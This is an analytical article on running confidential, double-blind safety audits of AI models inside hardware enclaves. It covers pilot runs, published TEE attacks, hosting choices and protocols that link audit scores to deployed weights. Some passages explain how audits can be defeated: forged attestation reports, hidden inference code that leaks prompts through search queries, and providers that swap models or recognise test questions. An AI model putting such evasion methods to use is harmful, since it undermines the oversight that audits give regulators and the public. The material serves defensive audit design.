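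Rowstron's design also hides only the owner's secrets. The owner sees which files the reader requests and at the end receives a full log, including every question. An auditor that wanted to keep its questions secret would have to load all the records into the enclave before asking anything, and keep the log from the owner. The auditor could then add its own records with known faults to measure how many the reader misses.

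## Running the audit: what the 2024 and 2026 pilots did and found

OpenMined has helped run two rounds of double-blind evaluations on real enclave hardware. The 2024 run, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, was a rehearsal in which neither the model nor the test was secret. In 2026, Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model and two outside evaluators supplied unreleased prompts.

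| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Auditor | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Reserved prompts from MLCommons; Singapore's own prompts |
| Host | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX processor, one NVIDIA H100 |
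| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Google's services |
| Code review | Both sides could read everything | Some of Google's code stayed closed |
| Time taken | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published |

### The 2024 rehearsal

GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models. The institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology problems, in place of a confidential test.

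Each organisation set up a small cluster of ordinary computers running a Datasite, a PySyft server that stores an organisation's private assets and controls access to them. The enclave ran on a third system, rented from Azure. Before the three could communicate, both organisations had to approve the connection and change their firewall rules to let in traffic from the other parties.

A researcher then wrote the evaluation using mock assets, and reviewers on both sides approved it. PySyft moved the real model and questions into the enclave over an encrypted channel, ran the model, and returned the results only to the researcher who had started the run. The enclave then shut down, and its software erased any remaining data.

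Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the whole audit at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 per cent of the total. Writing and approving the evaluation took the other 27 minutes or so. The team attributed the 71 seconds to immature software that more engineering would easily speed up. Its main finding was the time spent on approval, and it called for research into ways of avoiding this.

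Approval would probably take much longer in a real audit than the 27 minutes it took in the pilot, which would add only 9 per cent to a five-hour test. In the pilot, everyone who had to agree was available at once, the reviewers could read all the code, and nobody risked losing a secret by approving it. The team also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal permission to take part. That number would have been more useful, but their account doesn't include it.

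Asking GPT-2 five questions could not reveal anything of interest about a model's knowledge of biology. OpenMined says the rehearsal gave useful feedback on missing security and usability features but did not reach the central milestone of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

### The 2026 runs on Gemini

Google's announcement overstates Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's standing by calling it a "frontier class" model. According to MINT Research, Google described it at its release in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it was about a year old when the pilots took place in July and August 2026. For a test of secrecy, though, the model's standing mattered less than the fact that its weights were a real trade secret.

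The first evaluator, AVERI, is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its test prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. For the pilot, MLCommons provided prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

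MLCommons keeps this reserve so it can replace prompts after use. Sending a reserve prompt through a provider's API would expose it to the provider, and MLCommons could no longer be sure it was fresh. If an enclave works as intended, the prompt can return to the reserve after the test. This could save a lot of money for an organisation that has to pay people to write thousands of prompts under strict confidentiality rules.

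The arrangement also meant that the auditor, AVERI, was a different organisation from the owner of the test material, MLCommons. AVERI representatives had sat on the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards and grading rules, but MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely with those groups. The enclave hid the prompts from Google but not from AVERI, so MLCommons still had to trust its auditor with them, as in an ordinary audit.

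The test ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with one 80-gigabyte H100, using Confidential Space, Google's service for running shared work in an enclave. The software included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini, and NVIDIA's attestation tools. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave at the start. The model server then communicated through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, so its traffic did not need to cross a network.

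MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with specially tuned AI models. In this run, AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the run is not evidence that an auditor can hide automated grading code inside an enclave.

Readers can use the published hardware description to estimate the maximum size of the Gemini model. If the whole model was in the GPU's memory, it must have fewer than 40 billion weights at two bytes per weight, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte. Google may not mind this, but a provider that wants to keep its model's size secret should agree in advance on what the auditor may publish about the hardware as well as the answers.

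Much less is known about Singapore's run. The institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined says Google could not see the prompts or responses in this run either.

### A result that only the participants know

According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Nobody has published a safety score from the pilots, although AILuminate results are usually published as an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts AVERI ran, and they give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Outsiders therefore know that the procedure worked well enough to produce answers, but they have learned nothing about how safely Gemini behaved.

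It's also unclear whether hiding the prompts affected the score. AILuminate would be well suited to testing this because it has both public practice prompts and reserved ones, and an auditor could run both sets in the same enclave. If the sets were equally difficult and the model did much better on the public prompts, it might have learned from them. The published accounts don't describe such a comparison.

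Everyone who wrote the technical report had a stake in the project. Half of its 30 authors work at Google, including Andrew Trask, who is also at OpenMined. The others come from OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. Brundage says AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free API credits from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. The authors had little to gain from admitting weaknesses, so those admissions are credible, but their security claims would be more convincing if outsiders had tried to break the system.

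### What fell short

The most serious shortfall was that Google's inference code for Gemini kept some proprietary functions, and AVERI could not inspect them or check all of them against an allow-list. The plan had been to build the hidden code entirely from open-source functions that the allow-list could check, but doing this for Gemini would have taken more engineering work than the project could manage. AVERI knew about the remaining proprietary functions and accepted them.

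The allow-list was supposed to stop the inference code from leaking the prompts. For the unchecked functions, AVERI had to trust that Google had not written code that leaked them, and rely on the rest of the enclave's software to block any leak. Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them unless its own unchecked code leaked them. There is no sign that this happened, but a double-blind test is meant to remove the need to trust the provider's honesty.

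The second shortfall looks easier to fix. Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system's builds without Google's private signing keys, but developers of other software often build an unsigned version that anyone can reproduce, then sign it.

The third shortfall is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The 2024 arrangement was better in this respect, because the companies that checked the enclave were separate from the company whose model was supposedly being audited. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their setup required more trust in Google, and they plan to return to all these problems.

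Both pilot teams cited existing figures for how much the hardware protection slows a model down instead of measuring it themselves. Timing Gemini on the same prompts with the protection on and off would have been valuable, and Google could have used public prompts to keep the reserved ones secret.

### The cost of getting people to agree

Both teams concluded that organising people was harder than running the computation, but Trask and colleagues do not report how many hours the legal agreements and code review took in 2026. An H100 rents for a few dollars an hour, so even a short meeting of lawyers and engineers would cost more than many hours of computing.

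OpenMined lists some practical problems it has met in almost ten years of work on PySyft. It had to connect organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls, and to send data through channels they already trusted. Organisations that share a machine may have conflicting rules about what to trust. They also update their software at different times, which can stop their systems from working together. Academic work on privacy technology gives these problems little attention, but any one of them could delay an audit for weeks.

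Some of this work should take less time in repeat audits. Two organisations that have negotiated a contract and approved an operating system can reuse both. But companies often change their inference code to make their models faster, and each change could require another review. A small change to one function should need less review than a new program, as long as the auditor can see exactly what changed. Reports on future pilots would be more informative if they included the staff time spent on the first run and on each repeat.

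Hiding a model's architecture from reviewers is another unsolved problem. In 2024, the researchers hoped to do this through deferred execution, in which an outside reviewer describes operations and the system later runs them on the real model. The reviewer would work with named parts of the model without seeing how the provider had built them. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still list this as future work.

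A shared platform might let many tests rely on one agreement. MLCommons already runs one for medicine, called MedPerf. It was designed for federated evaluation, in which a developer sends its model to several hospitals and each runs it on its own patients' data. This keeps the data inside the hospitals, but the developer has to share its model. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Google's Confidential Space, the service used in the Gemini pilots. An enclave can protect the developer's model as well as the patients' data. If MLCommons or a similar body offered standard terms for testing language models, each new auditor and provider would have less to negotiate.

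### Models that need many GPUs

Leading models are growing beyond a trillion parameters, as Trask and colleagues note, which is far too many for a single GPU like the one in the pilots. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bytes each needs at least

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{P \times b}{m} \right\rceil$$

Storing a trillion parameters of one byte each takes 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. With two bytes per parameter, it takes 25.

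These figures cover only the weights. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. A model with 100 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, would need about 0.4 megabytes for each token. Handling 64 conversations of 10,000 tokens at once would therefore take about 262 gigabytes in addition to the memory for the weights.

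| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Fits the weights (1,000 GB)? | Fits the conversations too (1,262 GB)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 80 GB | No | No |
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | No | No |
| 8 H200s | About 1,130 GB | Yes | No |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | Yes | Barely |
| 8 B200s | About 1,440 GB | Yes | Yes |

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100 and H200. GPUs of all three types usually come eight to a machine, so a single B200 machine could hold this example. An auditor could also save memory by running fewer conversations at once, though this would take longer. Models whose weights fill several terabytes still need more than one machine.

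Splitting a model between GPUs gives the host new places to spy on it, because the GPUs have to exchange activations, which can reveal information about both the prompts and the weights. The system must therefore protect the links between GPUs as well as encrypt each GPU's memory.

How much data crosses these links depends on how engineers divide the model. In one common method, every GPU holds a slice of each layer, and the GPUs combine their results twice per layer. If each layer passes on 16,384 numbers of two bytes, one exchange carries about 33 kilobytes per token. A model with 100 layers needs 200 exchanges, or about 6.6 megabytes per token. Alternatively, one machine can hold the first 50 layers and a second machine the rest, so the 33 kilobytes pass between them only once per token. It makes sense to slice layers within a machine, where links are fastest, and to divide the model by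 layer between machines, where encryption is more likely to cause delays.

Pour Demain's test on eight H200s showed that a large model can run in protected mode on a single machine. The H100 and H200 don't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a machine, so a host with the right equipment might try to tap it. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in the Blackwell generation. Ordinary clusters often let network cards read GPU memory directly to speed up traffic between machines. A protected cluster has to encrypt the data before a network card handles it, or treat the card as another trusted device with its own attestation.

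Checking the machines also gets more complicated. With two machines and 16 GPUs, the auditor has 18 pieces of hardware evidence to verify instead of two. The machines must check each other before they exchange keys, because a dishonest host could otherwise add its own machine to the cluster and receive part of the model. If one machine fails during a long test, its replacement must pass the same checks.

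Encryption doesn't hide when the GPUs communicate or how much they send, so the timing leaks that worried the 2024 team would remain. The team also asked who would track the progress of a large test and how the parties would split the computing bill. A small nonprofit might be able to afford one H100 for a day but not a large cluster for a week.

### Tests that use tools or the internet

The published accounts of the pilots describe a model answering prompts, which is the easiest kind of test to isolate. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind methods to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies. In a realistic cybersecurity test, the model usually has to run programs and may also have to search the web or attack another computer.

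Internet access makes it much harder to keep the prompts secret. If a secret question asks how to modify a certain virus, the model may search for the virus by name. The search company would see the query, and if that company were Google, it might also be running the model. Sites the model visited could learn more from the pages it opened. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the search company has to read the query to answer it.

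Hidden code could also use these requests to smuggle out data. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a 20-token search query can carry up to 340 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Limits on the final score would not prevent this leak if the model could send such a query during the test.

The auditor could put saved copies of web pages inside the enclave and let the model search only those. Nobody outside would see the queries, and the auditor could repeat the test under the same conditions. But if the model needed a page that the auditor had not saved, it could look less capable than it is. This method probably suits research questions with a known set of sources better than open-ended tasks.

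A hacking test can likewise use practice targets on a network isolated from the internet. The targets need their own virtual machines, and in a large test they may need their own enclaves. Both sides have to check all of these. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test whose agents were supposed to be isolated, so the auditor should also test the network's isolation with harmless programs before connecting the model.

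## Choosing who controls the machine, given known hardware attacks

In autumn 2025, two groups of academic researchers showed that a host could break an enclave's guarantees with cheap equipment and no help from any manufacturer. This contradicts Trask and colleagues, who argue that a host could do so only by colluding with the manufacturer, and that even a cloud company that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data.

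The argument still holds against a host that doesn't tamper with the hardware, provided the chip and the software have no unpatched flaws. But a host willing to open the server can break some enclaves by itself, so the auditor and the provider need to decide who will have physical access to the server.

### Breaks published in 2025 and 2026

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks require someone to attach a device between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) extended WireTap to newer servers using second-hand parts that cost under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

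A more recent attack needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) combined two flaws, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, in AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What failed | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory in SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs; AMD chips also affected | Intel: outside its promises, though a setting on newer chips gives some extra protection |
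| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Intel: outside its promises |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; secret keys inside AMD's protected virtual machines; NVIDIA's attestation as a consequence | Intel and AMD: outside their promises, no fix planned |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Nothing special | Attestation on AMD's Milan processors | AMD acknowledged MilanLaunchy and issued a security brief |

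TEE.fail matters most for audits because it works against TDX, which protected the Gemini pilot. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that this takes about 15 minutes. The researchers then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still received Intel's highest trust rating. A forger could just as easily insert the measurements an auditor expects.

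The same team passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer, so they didn't need to compromise a GPU. Software inside the protected virtual machine normally confirms that the right GPU is attached. But an attacker who can forge an Intel report can claim that this software is running when it isn't.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its on-board memory, although NVIDIA's next generation does. The weights and prompts in the GPU's memory were therefore unencrypted while Gemini ran in the pilot. This memory is inside the same package as the processor, so it would be much harder to tap than a server's removable memory modules.

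Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys. A host with that secret can claim to run any firmware version. This undermines one of the reasons Trask and colleagues give for trusting closed firmware, that a machine can't misreport its version. An auditor therefore gains nothing by insisting on a recent version, and the safest response is to reject all Milan processors.

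A host may not need to attack the chip if the software around it has flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious. One of these, an unmeasured setting, would have let a malicious insider at Meta load harmful code. Companies can correct such mistakes, as WhatsApp did, but only once someone has found them.

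### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as timing, power use or the pattern of a program's memory accesses. The host can often observe these with its own software. Gloria Z describes two earlier attacks, Spectre and Foreshadow, that made processors expose protected memory to other programs on the same machine. Another attack, CounterSEVeillance, recovered secrets from the counters that measure a processor's performance.

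Model weights are a possible target too. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

Manufacturers can patch many side channels, though the patches sometimes slow the machine down. For example, AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues got around this by physically observing the memory traffic. Renting a whole machine removes some of these risks by keeping out other customers, but the host can still observe everything it could before.

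### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

Intel's older enclaves for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel achieved this with simpler encryption, which no longer protects against someone altering memory or replaying its old contents. Intel says it disclosed these limits in 2021, so it didn't register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel did not change that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a short announcement.

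Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing chips. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, doubts that a hardware fix will come soon, since Intel dropped the older, stronger design partly because it was slow.

The manufacturers assume that servers sit in guarded buildings whose owners won't attack them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, says that the security model excludes invasive physical attacks by whoever hosts the hardware, though AMD has begun to narrow this exclusion. Trusting the host is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator. The cloud company has no interest in the bank's records and would lose customers if it stole them.

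When the provider hosts the audit, however, it has physical access to the machine, even though it must not see the prompts. The manufacturers never promised to protect against such access.

### What a stolen attestation key changes

If a host only reads an enclave's memory, it learns the secrets, but the agreed program still runs and the score is still correct. A stolen attestation key is worse because the thief can sign a report describing software that isn't running. A dishonest provider could use the key to send the auditor to an unprotected computer, read the secret test prompts and return an invented score.

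A list of approved machines limits the damage from stolen keys. As Sakurai points out, the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to a particular chip, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine won't match a chip on the list. The list doesn't protect against the host, which has physical access to the listed machine.

Repeating the test on several hosts makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose that each of $N$ independent hosts has a probability $p$ of being dishonest. At least one honest host will reveal a false result unless all of them cheat, but a single dishonest host is enough to leak the secrets:

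$$P(\text{all cheat}) = p^N \qquad P(\text{secrets leak}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$, going from one host to three cuts the chance that all cheat from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, but raises the chance of a leak to 14 per cent. An auditor could therefore run most of its secret questions on one host and repeat on another only those it is willing to risk leaking. The provider would still have to send its weights to both hosts, and may refuse.

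### Google's position in the Gemini pilot

Google was the provider, host and attestation verifier. This did not endanger the weights, which Google already had, and AVERI did not need to enter the data centre. The prompts were much less well protected, because Google could have obtained them without colluding with anyone.

The machine's host could have attacked the hardware in its own building or had its verification service approve a false report. The host also supplied inference code that AVERI could not fully check.

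The Ritual engineer also argues that Google could easily put a backdoor into any enclave on its cloud. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines and signs the expected measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code. Some of the start-up data that the host supplies has no signed reference values. The argument is based on the design, and there is no evidence that Google has added a backdoor.

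The pilot still gave the prompts more protection than an API would have. Nobody could log them by accident, and an ordinary employee with access to the model's servers could not look them up. A physical attack would have required getting equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, and several people would probably have known about it.

### Four places to put the machine

The table shows which single party could break each protection by attacking the hardware. It applies when the auditor and the provider each verify the attestation themselves and the agreed code has no leaks.

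| Location | Who could read the auditor's prompts | Who could copy the provider's weights | Who could fake the report and the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's site | Provider | Nobody else alone | Provider |
| Auditor's site | Nobody else alone | Auditor | Auditor |
| Neutral cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Jointly guarded room | Nobody alone | Nobody alone | Nobody alone |

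The manufacturer isn't in the table because it would normally need a partner. It could certify a false key, but someone would still have to divert the prompts or weights to the wrong machine. A manufacturer that had hidden a backdoor in the chip might need less help.

Providers are likely to prefer keeping the machine at their own sites, where the weights face no new danger. An auditor with a few hundred replaceable questions may accept this. Moving the machine to the auditor's site protects the questions but puts the weights at risk, and stolen weights are harder to replace than questions.

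A neutral cloud provider seems the best choice for most commercial audits, because it has little to gain from stealing either side's secrets and a large business to lose. Such a provider may be hard to find, however, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models and have invested in other AI companies. A smaller host may have fewer conflicts of interest but weaker physical security.

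If both sides guard the server room together, they don't have to trust a single host. MIRI's proposed rules for monitored data centres would suit such a room. Under them, guards or cameras would continuously record who enters and which devices they touch, and teams of people with different backgrounds would watch one another. In an audit, each side could also put its own lock on the server's cage.

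The two sides must also control the machine before it enters the room, because someone could steal its attestation key before then. They could choose a server at random from a supplier's stock and reset its Intel keys together. For a test that lasts an afternoon, the guards would need to stay only until the enclave had shut down and both sides had their results.

### Proving which building the machine is in

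An auditor that has agreed to use a neutral cloud needs evidence that the machine is in that cloud, which an ordinary Intel report doesn't provide. The Ritual engineer notes that anyone can download Google's published firmware, run it on a machine at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

Confidential Space, which the pilot used, adds a token signed by Google. If an unrelated company were being audited on Google's cloud, this signature would be useful evidence that Google controlled the machine.

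Sakurai's system lets any organisation provide such evidence. The organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips, recording the chip's unique identifier. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the manufacturer's evidence matches the one in the certificate. In tests on Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate at once, without waiting for the manufacturer, if it sells a machine or suspects an attack.

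Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only with that company's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies. Sakurai's scheme could cover a room run jointly by an auditor and a provider, with both signing the certificate. None of these schemes protects against an attack by the organisation that signs the certificate, a case Sakurai explicitly excludes.

### Whether rivals can rely on enclaves

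Gloria Z, who wrote her analysis during a MIRI fellowship and speaks only for herself, considers today's enclaves too vulnerable for verifying a treaty between states, where the inspected country has physical access to the chips and may have influence over their manufacturer. She thinks that years of adversarial testing and more open hardware could fix most of the flaws, and that companies selling private AI services have a commercial reason to pay for the work. She thinks the hardest problem is that somebody has to create and certify the chips' keys.

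The Ritual engineer describes how one government might bring about the collusion that Trask and colleagues consider unlikely, by secretly ordering a cloud company to intercept an enclave's traffic and the chip maker to hand over its keys. The engineer's example is the US national security letter, of which the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters legally cover only limited records, such as subscriber and billing details, so the government would need a stronger order. The engineer also admits to guessing that manufacturers keep the keys. Still, the three main manufacturers and the three largest cloud companies are all American, and a foreign auditor could reasonably count that as a single point of failure.

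Naci Cankaya's working paper for MIRI avoids this problem by treating every chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the data entering and leaving the inspected country's AI servers, while the country keeps the data. Inspectors later pick random samples, and the country must supply the matching data to a sealed, guarded facility. There, processors from different supply chains repeat the computation and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed format may leave the facility. A malicious chip might still read the secrets, but it would have no connection to send them out.

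Cankaya published the design as a draft to invite criticism, and nobody has shown that the whole system works. It also needs far more equipment and supervision than a single audit would normally justify.

Cankaya doesn't require perfect security, because a country that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid being caught even once. If $q$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

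$$q \times C > G$$

This helps explain why the same enclave could be adequate for companies but not for rival states. Suppose a set of prompts is worth $1 million to a cloud company and exposure would cost it $1 billion. A chance of detection $q$ above 0.1 per cent would deter the company. If a state valued a rival's weights at $1 billion and put the cost of exposure at $2 billion, $q$ would have to exceed 50 per cent. A successful forgery passes attestation, so attestation adds little to $q$, and deterrence depends mainly on guards, inspections and whistleblowers.

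Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclave firmware until 2025 and blogs as deeglaze, thinks customers have to trust their host in any case. She thinks the purpose of an enclave is to prevent a generally honest host from complying with secret demands for its customers' data. On this view, physical attacks are a reason to choose the host carefully, but they don't make enclaves useless.

Trask and colleagues also argue for enclaves by comparing them with the contracts and no-logging promises that auditors rely on now. Those promises can fail through carelessness. With an enclave, the provider would have to attack the system deliberately to see the prompts, and the auditor can still keep the contract. This is a convincing reason to use an enclave for prompts that the auditor would otherwise send through an API.

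The comparison is less helpful for secrets that their owner would otherwise not share. A provider that tests through its own API keeps its weights on its own systems, so moving them to an enclave elsewhere creates a new risk. An auditor might also have prompts about biological weapons that it would never send through an API under any contract. For those prompts, the enclave has to be safe enough to justify running a test that would otherwise not take place.

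## Tying the result to the model that is deployed

An enclave audit can show that an agreed program ran certain weights on certain prompts and produced a certain score. The model customers use normally runs on other machines, and the audit gives no evidence about which weights those machines hold. Trask and colleagues describe no comparison between the Gemini weights in their pilot and the ones Google serves to the public. Nothing suggests that the two differed, but anyone relying on the result would have to trust Google that they were the same.

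Providers can have ordinary reasons to serve a different model from the one that was audited. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company can save money by substituting a smaller or compressed model, or may send requests to another version when the right one is overloaded. A dishonest provider could swap models on only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and reserve the real model for those.

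### From a score to an answer

The remedy is to attach the same fingerprint of the weights to the audit result and to the service:

1. The provider chooses a version of the model and publishes a hash of its weights, $h_W = H(W)$, which commits it to them without revealing them.
2. The audit enclave hashes the weights it receives and runs the test. It then signs a statement containing $h_W$, a hash of the test and grading code, and the score.
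3. The auditor puts the statement in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
4. The provider serves the model from enclaves whose software hashes the weights on arrival and shuts down if the result isn't $h_W$.
5. Before sending a question, the customer's software checks the serving enclave's attestation and looks for the same $h_W$ in the log. A regulator can do the same.

A provider could keep one such enclave for inspectors and serve everyone else from ordinary machines. The safest safeguard is for every customer's software to refuse a connection that fails the check. If customers' software doesn't do this, a regulator can pose as a customer and check a random sample of sessions. If a share $\rho$ of sessions goes to unapproved machines, $n$ checks miss all of them with probability $(1-\rho)^n$. With $\rho = 0.1$, 44 checks bring this below 1 per cent, as long as the provider can't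 tell the regulator from other customers.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol along these lines, developed at the University of Cambridge. It is meant to let users verify which weights and code the auditor tested, which version of the audit produced the score, and whether a given answer came from the audited model. The weights and test data stay secret, while the hashes and build instructions are public. Each user's session runs in a new enclave with empty memory, so no trace of one user's prompts reaches the next user.

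The design assumes one attacker who can read and alter network traffic, and another who controls the machine and can copy its memory, restore an earlier state or watch side channels. It doesn't try to prevent attacks that only take the service offline. Everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. Amazon Web Services both made the hardware for the prototype and hosted it, so a single company could have broken the guarantees.

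The protocol has three stages. The first is optional and lets the provider compress a model that is too large for the audit enclave. An enclave receives the full model $M$, quantizes it to $M_q$ by storing each weight in fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hashes of $M$ and $M_q$.

In the second stage, the provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave and send it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox, so neither the model's code nor the auditor's can tamper with the rest of the program. It releases one aggregate result and a signed statement for the public log.

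In the third stage, a serving enclave downloads the earlier statements, receives the weights and shuts down if the weights' hash doesn't match the one in those statements. It returns each answer with a signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If an answer is harmful, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

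According to the protocol's text, the audit statement covers the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, and publishes the result separately. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone put a different score beside a genuine signature, so implementers should sign the result too.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AWS Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so the model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, ran on CPUs. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: XSum (summarising news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (users' messages, some of them meant to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave, and an uncompressed version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

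| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the cost of the four-core machine without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

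Schnabl and colleagues don't report how long a whole audit took, only that copying the model into the enclave took at most two minutes. The median summary was 38 tokens long, so 500 summaries come to about 19,000 tokens. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating them would take almost three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU.

Most of this slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. The team guessed that a GPU enclave would reduce the overhead to about five times. The worst slowdown that Schambach and colleagues later measured on an H200 was smaller.

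The compression stage is a weaker part of the design. The signed statement proves only that $M_q$ was made from $M$, although Schnabl and colleagues say this stage lets a provider deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is a valid approximation. In their results, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full one, though much of this gap came from answers in the wrong format. The toxicity rates look similar, but each is based on only about a dozen toxic answers, too few to show that compression makes no difference. An auditor should test the version that customers will use, or at least both versions on part of the benchmark.

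### Chaining several audits with Cove

Attestable Audits fits one provider, one auditor and a fixed sequence of stages. But one company might train a model, a second adapt it for hospitals and a third host it, while one auditor tests it for dangerous knowledge and another for medical errors. With single-purpose protocols, engineers have to work out who trusts what for each new arrangement.

*Cove*, a framework presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, instead builds audits from reusable attested computations. Each computation can be treated as a link from the hash of its input to the hash of its output. In the hospital example, the chain would be

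$$h_{\text{base}} \rightarrow h_{\text{adapted}} \rightarrow (h_{\text{adapted}}, \text{score}_1, \text{score}_2) \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

A verifier checks the signature on each link and confirms that its output hash matches the next link's input hash. If the hospital company adapts the model again, the chain no longer connects the old scores to the model's answers, and both auditors have to repeat their tests, though they can use the same protocol.

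*Cove* describes three uses: answers from a model with an attested capability, confidential benchmarks, and checks in which two sides verify each other's capabilities. It comes with open-source code for Intel TDX and demonstrates the confidential benchmark from start to finish. Reusable parts should reduce engineering work, but a customer still has to decide which links in the chain to demand. A longer chain also relies on more programs and machines, any of which could have a flaw.

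### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A deployed AI system includes more than its weights. A system prompt (standing instructions read before the user's message) can change the model's tone and what it refuses. Filters may block some questions or answers, and a router may send easy questions to a cheaper model.

| Change after the audit | Does $h_W$ change? | What the parties need to attest |
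|---|---|---|
| The provider compresses the stored weights | Yes | The new weights, with a new test |
| The server compresses the weights after hashing them | No | The serving software and its start-up options |
| The provider rewrites the system prompt | No | A hash of the prompt, in the audit result and with each answer |
| The provider adds or removes a filter | No | The filter's code, its settings and any weights of its own |
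| A router sends some questions to another model | Not for the audited model | The router, and the model behind each answer |
| The provider updates the model | Yes | The new weights, with a new test |

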